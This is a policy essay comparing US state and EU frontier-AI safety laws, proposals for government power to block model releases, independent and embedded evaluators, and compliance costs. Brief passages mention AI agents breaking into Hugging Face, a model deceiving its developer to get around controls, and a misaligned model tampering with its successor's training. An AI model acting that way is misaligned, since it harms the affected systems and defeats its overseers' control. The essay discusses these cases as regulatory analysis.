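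The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

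SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for safety plans, as a California Assembly analysis noted of an earlier version of the bill. This gives developers a reason to promise little, since the state can fine them for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones. Publication partly offsets this incentive because journalists and rivals can compare the plans. A developer that materially changes its plan must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

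New York's legislature had passed a different bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with wording almost identical to California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days, and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules.

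Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first of the three states to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak framework.

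The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Signing the voluntary EU Code is one way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and has to show compliance in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter goes further than the state laws by requiring signatories to run evaluations. According to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories also commit to deciding whether to go ahead with a model based on the risks they find. They still choose their own criteria for an acceptable risk.

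| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | All providers of covered models; small firms may report in less detail |
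| What they publish | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries | Framework, risk summaries and redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
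| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Concentration of power as a listed risk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |

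Fines for large companies can be much higher in the EU than in California. A company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could owe €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation that did harm or threatened public safety.

SB 53 and the EU Code differ in which incidents companies must report, as well as in how soon. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury, and no one has put the damage near $1 billion. So on a plain reading, SB 53 required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU Code separately covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and requires a company to report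 them within five days of learning that its model was involved.

Only officials see most of what the companies report. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will give the public only yearly summaries without company names. The reports let these governments check developers better than before, but citizens have to trust their governments to do so.

### Where concentration of power appears

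All three state laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight;
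- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

None of the three laws mentions concentration of power, and their definition of catastrophic risk excludes most ways someone could use AI to seize power. Suppose the head of an AI company directs thousands of agents to take over the army's command systems. The agents are obeying orders, so they have not escaped anyone's control. The attack does not fit the second category either, because a human supervises it. However many people the plan kills, it is a catastrophic risk under these laws only if the plotters also want a weapon of mass destruction.

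The laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". State legislators had practical reasons not to regulate it, but it is the institution with the most power to abuse. In its findings, the California Legislature attributes catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions", which is nearly the same division into misuse and accidents that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in 2019.

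An appendix to the EU Code names five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and lists concentration of power as one of many examples. Signatories must use the five types to look for systemic risks, but each company decides whether concentration of power is a systemic risk of its own model. They must always assess four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts this specific list with American guidance, which describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing types of risk.

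The mention of power is rather weak because the choice is left to the company. A company whose models run half the ministries in Europe would have to tell a regulator that its own success endangers society, which few companies are likely to do. Companies must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and this does cover part of the problem, such as a model that secretly steers voters.

The New York and Illinois laws come closest to the power-based approach in their registration requirements. Before operating a frontier model in either state, a large developer must register and, if it is privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This requirement would serve a purpose even if no model ever caused an accident. However, a publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more, and there may be no such owner. A list of owners also doesn't show who can give a model orders.

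### Employees who report their employer

Human staff can refuse an order or expose it, so protecting them limits what a company's leaders can do in secret. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, but they don't have to share a report with an officer accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

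SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them discovers that executives have secretly trained a model to put their private orders above its published rules, the employee can report a violation if this breaks the company's framework or makes its public statements false. Otherwise the employee has to show a danger from catastrophic risk, and an obedient model that helps its owners gain power does not meet the law's definition of that risk. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff, but mainly when they report something illegal. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still welcomes SB 53 as a step forward for giving employees a secure way to raise concerns.

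The Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same protections. New York's RAISE Act has no such protections, although the state's labour law protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct. The EU Code lists a policy against retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protections were limited. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the EU's AI Office, and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

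### What 10²⁶ operations cost

A training-compute threshold is the number of computing operations above which a rule applies to a model. Reaching the state threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million in chip rental, assuming that one chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. At that speed, training would take 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is roughly 58 days on 50,000 chips. Salaries, data and failed experiments would cost extra.

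A start-up that spends $5 million on computing would reach less than 4% of the limit, so the state laws don't apply to it. A company that passes the limit but has only $50 million in yearly revenue must publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework, and the $1 million fines apply only to large developers. New York first planned to define large developers by computing power, but legislators replaced that definition with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

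Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. That would pay for about twenty training runs at the threshold. But the revenue test includes affiliated companies, so a large technology company cannot avoid the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

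New York's original bill also required a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). At the prices above, that test would have exempted nobody who exceeded the computing limit. It could have exempted some developers only if a chip-hour cost less than about $1.44.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers more companies. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a training run that costs $140 million now will cost $35 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's limit is ten times lower, so a training run that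 reaches it costs about $14 million now on the same assumptions. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the EU limit might soon include hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier.

A fixed limit can also become too high. Suppose the computing needed to train a model with a given ability halves every year. A dangerous model that takes 4×10²⁶ operations today would take 5×10²⁵ in three years, half the state limit, and the laws would no longer cover a new developer that built it. The revenue test keeps the main duties from reaching small companies as training gets cheaper, but it doesn't correct a limit that has become too high. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU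 threshold itself.

Outsiders may not know which companies have passed the limit. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) reports that in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI was the only large one. Other companies may have qualified without publishing how much computing they used.

### Harms that do not fit a list

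Several critics think this method excludes too much. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, points out that risk is traditionally the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size, and that nobody may be able to estimate either for new AI systems. Choosing which outcomes count is also a value judgement. Fry mainly criticises how the AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk levels, but the state laws involve similar judgements, since they count an incident that seriously injures 51 people and exclude the permanent surveillance of 10 million.

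Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies may redesign or relabel a system so that it no longer fits a regulated category, which improves compliance on paper while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz offers no measurements of this happening under AI laws, most of which were too new to study, so the argument is still a prediction. It is plausible for compute thresholds, because a developer can stay under a 10²⁶ threshold by stopping training at 9×10²⁵ operations.

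The words "single incident" create another gap. Ten separate AI-driven cyberattacks that each cost $200 million would do $2 billion in damage, but none would count as a catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a worse case, in which harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth and power worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe, even if no single event kills anyone.

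Legislators can answer that a rule needs a definite trigger. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that New York's first bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". A developer can count computing operations, but it can't tell in advance whether an official will think it has too much influence. A vague rule would also give officials a lot of power, which a government could use against a company that refused its demands.

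A law that imposes fines should avoid vague language, but that doesn't explain why the laws leave out power, because a trigger about power can be as definite as one about injuries. New York and Illinois already have one in their 5% ownership rule. A legislature could also require developers to report every government agency that pays them more than a fixed sum, or to name each person who can change a model's instructions without a second person's approval. An auditor could check both without waiting for an accident.

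## Proposals to let government block a model's release

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a dangerous general-purpose model. None of the three US state laws gives officials that power. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began asking Congress to create it. By October, critics were accusing the company of weakening its own proposal.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei that opened the campaign, explains why the company had previously asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have forced companies to run useless tests while missing the real dangers. Amodei thinks that period ended with Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws that it unsettled the whole cybersecurity field. He now compares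 frontier models to aircraft, which American manufacturers can't sell until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design.

Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged any of these risks unacceptable based on the tests.

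The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would apply to a company with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, once its budget grew large enough.

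Every six months, the developer would publish a report on all four risks. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the developer's most capable models, put questions to the company, and publish a review saying where it disagreed. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- the developer had not completed and published the required documents;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
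- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek a fine, a ban on new releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

### Two framings in one essay

The testing regime is harm-based, so a company could pass every test while half of a country's ministries came to depend on its models. Of the four dangers, automated research is the closest to a concern about power, because a company whose models do most of its research could pull far ahead of everyone else. But Anthropic's framework covers automated research only where it could make the other three dangers worse.

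Elsewhere in the June essay, Amodei uses the power-based framing. He warns that AI could allow a sudden seizure of power, for example by a government whose automated drones obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He proposes letting courts or other legitimate overseers stop autonomous weapons, and banning the domestic use of these weapons by law. He would also bar officials from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. These measures would be worth having even if no AI system ever malfunctioned.

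Amodei adds that companies can be dangerous too, citing the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state. He writes that AI will soon be so capable that he worries it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

He suggests two ways to constrain companies. One is regulation, for which he refers back to the testing regime and its four harms. The other is for AI companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do, as Anthropic does with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The essay's specific limits on state power would therefore be laws, while its only limit aimed at corporate power as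 such is voluntary.

It is reasonable to be stricter with governments, since they have armies and can imprison people. But the East India Company also had an army, and Amodei's own example suggests that companies need outside limits on more than four kinds of accident and misuse. Independent evaluators could provide one such limit by checking whether a few executives can secretly change a model's instructions, but Anthropic's framework doesn't call for this check.

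### From the framework to a draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill and the framework differ on most of the points that determine how strong the blocking power would be.

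| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing documents, an inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
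| Who may evaluate | Licences, official standards and ratings suggested | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
| Who pays evaluators | Government funding or a pooled fund suggested | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Who can order a block | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Congress may override a few specific functions, if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

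Both numbers in the draft come from California's SB 53, but the word "imminent" may matter more than either. If an evaluator thinks a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people over the next year, the expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the draft's limit. Yet a judge could easily decide that a 1% chance spread over a year is not imminent. Under the June framework, the agency would only have needed to find that the risk was significant.

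Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, which would also let the government stop risky models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge who owed no deference to it or to the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

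Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. The draft would have overridden frontier AI laws such as Illinois's, which requires a yearly audit. It would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its security rules and its treatment of automated research.

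Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the framework for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called its wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In the full reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse.

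The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a federal law. The first three are risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction. The fifth concerns the pace of frontier development.

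Amodei moved away from the October draft on state law. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also writes that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He has in mind liability for ordinary negligence, which is much weaker than the strict liability Weil wants.

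### Who checks the evaluators

A government can block a model only if it learns that the model is dangerous. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out that under the October draft, the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer chose.

An evaluator that sees only the finished model may discover a danger too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the danger behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because its business is testing models and it hopes to do embedded evaluations, but the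 July incident supports the argument.

The proposed solution is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. In his September essay, where he also called for slower development, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them. He cited the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the comparison with bank supervisors fails because they are there by government order, backed by the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning $80,000 would eventually apply for a job at the company. If evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, he expects the money to come from funders deeply invested in the company.

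Karpf prefers the comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and it would have risked losing all of that income by auditing strictly. In 2002, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

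One of Anthropic's arrangements resembles the Enron case more than the other. In September Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic to do so with Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. (Accenture was once Arthur Andersen's consulting arm, but it had separated from the firm before the Enron scandal.)

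METR, a nonprofit, joined as an embedded evaluator in October. Its stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. That answers part of Karpf's question about money. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

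Anthropic replies that some information about its models would help criminals or competitors, so the public has to rely on someone who can see it in confidence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It concedes in the Accenture announcement that nobody has yet settled how to fund such work or what evaluators may see. Six METR employees now have equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove sensitive details.

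METR's first reports under this arrangement, from November, give both sides some evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also wrote that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator captured by Anthropic would have had little reason to publish.

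The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, as it had kept the right to do. Readers therefore know how much they are missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement. This makes the staff's friendships and future careers matter more than they would if METR could publish everything.

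Anthropic's June framework contains several safeguards against "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluator. Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and spends four months on a model, while another charges $500,000 and takes two weeks. If both count as qualified, a developer in a hurry will choose the second, and the first will have to become quicker and cheaper or lose its customers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted this kind of competition under the October draft. The framework suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, with government or a common industry fund paying them, so that an evaluator could gain nothing by being lenient.

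Random assignment is probably the best of these ideas, but US regulators never adopted a similar system for credit-rating agencies, which had given high ratings to bad mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that issued them. The Senate voted for that system in 2010, but the final law left the decision to the regulators. Random assignment would also work poorly with few evaluators to choose from, and METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI.

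A government evaluator would avoid most of the problems with fees, and Anthropic's framework describes one as the ideal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government tests might be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. The institute was reviewing a different federal proposal, which would require tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Under that proposal, a company could release its model if the centre missed a deadline. If each test took six weeks and the centre could run two at a time, it would finish about 17 a year. With 30 releases a year, companies would release about 13 models without a completed test.

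Legal authority does not guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that AI evaluators, even with good access, may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions.

### When the government is the danger

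A government that can block dangerous models could also use that power to ruin a company that has offended the president. Anthropic had recent reason to worry about this. In the summer of 2026, federal export controls shut down two of its most advanced models, after what Politico described as a series of hurried phone calls between officials and company executives. Hashim reads the October draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government that had targeted it.

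An official can do harm with the power to block a model's release without using it. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day and a court takes 30 days to overturn an unjustified block. The developer would lose $1.5 billion even though it won the case. If an official privately offered not to block the model in return for a favour worth $200 million, such as a cheap contract or the dismissal of an outspoken executive, many companies would accept.

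Anthropic's framework offers three kinds of protection. The agency might have to persuade a court before acting. It might have to rely on one of the four listed grounds, so an official's own opinion of the danger would not be enough. It would also have to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standard, and any developer that objected would have a fast route to judicial review.

The second protection has a serious drawback. If the evaluator missed a danger that government scientists had found, perhaps using classified information about a terrorist group, the agency could not act on their finding. A lenient evaluator could then protect a model from the government as well as from bad publicity.

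The October draft relied mainly on courts. It would also have banned every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model, apparently in response to the events of the summer. But Cimino said the new power would not replace export controls or other national security authorities. That is hard to reconcile with the ban, at least if a future export control could again force a company to take a model offline.

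Cimino compares the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace hazards, where the government asks a judge to order an employer to remove the danger. Mowshowitz replies that a judge can issue such an order immediately, before hearing from the employer. He thinks a power to block AI models has to work at least that fast, with arguments heard afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also takes the risk of abuse seriously, and thinks a formal power that companies can quickly challenge is much better than the improvised one the government used in the summer.

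The June framework offers a compromise that addresses much of this objection. In an emergency, an agency could block a model immediately, but the block would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. With a ten-day limit, an unjustified block would cost the company in the example at most $500 million, a third of the earlier loss. That would still frighten most developers, but it seems acceptable if the alternative is to leave a model available for weeks while it helps people make weapons.

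None of these protections does much about favouritism. A government could help a friendly developer by not bringing a case against it. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Anthropic's framework says that no developer may gain an advantage on unrelated grounds, but the only company it expressly allows to go to court is one facing a penalty. Public reviews by evaluators would help, because journalists and rivals could see when the agency had ignored a danger that an evaluator had found.

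### The White House Accord

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration got companies to agree to outside evaluation voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that the Accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. By October, Anthropic was working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as well as METR and Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

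The pledge is very open to interpretation. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz considers the assessors good choices and the company's claim plausible, but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

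Karpf's objection to voluntary monitoring also applies to the Accord, because a company that never let in an outside evaluator would be breaking a promise but not a law. Companies may still hesitate to disappoint an administration that took two of Anthropic's models offline in the summer. That pressure could make the pledges more effective, but it has none of the limits Anthropic wants on a formal power to block releases.

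## Whether safety rules entrench large companies: data protection law and AI lobbying

The main reason to think that safety rules entrench large companies is that much of the cost of tests, audits and safety reports stays the same however many customers a developer has. Examining a model that earns $600 million a year takes roughly as many biologists, security engineers and lawyers as examining one that earns a hundred times more. Simple arithmetic supports this argument up to a point.

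Suppose a safety law costs each company it covers $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend 3.3%, more than a hundred times the share. A company with revenue just under the state laws' $500 million threshold would spend almost nothing, because the main duties would not apply to it. New York's law also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

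The revenue threshold protects newcomers while they are small but penalizes them for growing. The table below assumes that every company has a 20% profit margin before compliance costs, which is high for an AI developer.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit without the law | Profit with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $499 million | 0% | $99.8 million | $99.8 million |
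| $510 million | 3.9% | $102 million | $82 million |
| $600 million | 3.3% | $120 million | $100 million |
| $68 billion | 0.03% | $13.6 billion | $13.58 billion |

If the company grows from $499 million to $510 million, its yearly profit falls by almost $18 million, and it has to reach about $599 million before it earns as much as it did below the line. Penalties like this can change how companies behave. In 2016 the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed that unusually many French firms have just under 50 employees, the size at which many French labour rules start to apply.

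Frontier developers have less reason to stay small. A company that doubles its revenue every year gets from $500 million to $600 million in just over three months, and investors who put billions into it want it to keep growing. At 5% growth a year, the same climb takes almost four years, so the penalty for crossing $500 million matters more for slower companies. A legislature could remove most of that penalty by making the cost rise gradually. If the state tested the models itself and charged each developer 0.5% of its revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $20 million, a company earning $600 million would pay $500,000, and only companies earning $4.5 billion or more would pay the maximum.

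*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues more generally that compliance is affordable. Developers that use more computing power tend to have more resources for dealing with regulators, so compliance would be a small fraction of their development spending. Whether this is right depends on the price. A training run that just reaches the state threshold costs about $140 million in chip rental, so $20 million would be 14% of that, compared with 2% of a billion-dollar run. But Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on evaluation with Accenture. If a law required every large developer to spend that much on evaluation, the cost would be a third of the smaller company's revenue and 0.3% of Anthropic's. That would probably entrench the leaders, even if small developers were still exempt.

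Large developers also have advantages unrelated to safety law. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes one of them, the cost of switching. Once a business has built its software around one company's models, moving to another is expensive, so a developer can offer good terms to win customers and raise its prices later. If the largest developers gain market share after a safety law takes effect, the law may have had little to do with it. To measure the law's effect, researchers need to compare companies before and after it, ideally alongside similar companies that it did not affect.

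### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence of this kind comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, lets people see and erase the data companies hold about them, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It applies to companies anywhere that handle EU residents' data, and unlike the state AI laws, it covers small companies as well as large ones.

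*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video hosting. These suppliers usually handle visitors' personal data, so a website that uses a careless one takes a legal risk. Throughout 2018 the researchers repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15%, and the supplier market was 17% more concentrated. Three quarters of the cuts came within two days of the deadline, so other causes are unlikely.

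Market concentration can rise even when every supplier loses business. Suppose one supplier serves 60 websites and two others serve 20 each. After a new rule takes effect, the large supplier loses 2 websites and the small ones lose 6 and 7. The total falls by 15%, from 100 to 85, but the large supplier's share rises from 60% to 68%. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, and here it rises by 17%, from 0.440 to 0.516.

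In the real market, Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers because those suppliers had better products or seemed more likely to obey the law. Concentration did not depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that websites, not their visitors, were choosing which suppliers to keep.

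By the end of 2018, websites' use of suppliers and the concentration of the market had returned to their earlier levels. The exception was advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. It is hard to say why the rest of the market recovered. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, and that growth could have hidden a lasting loss. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was small. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose while most suppliers lost market share.

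Customers could also avoid AI developers that are exempt from a safety law. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one whose developer publishes a safety framework and an audit, and a small competitor may have neither. But the hospital would have much less reason to drop a small supplier than a website did in 2018, because the GDPR made websites answerable for the data they shared with suppliers, while the state AI laws put duties only on developers. The small developer could also publish a framework voluntarily.

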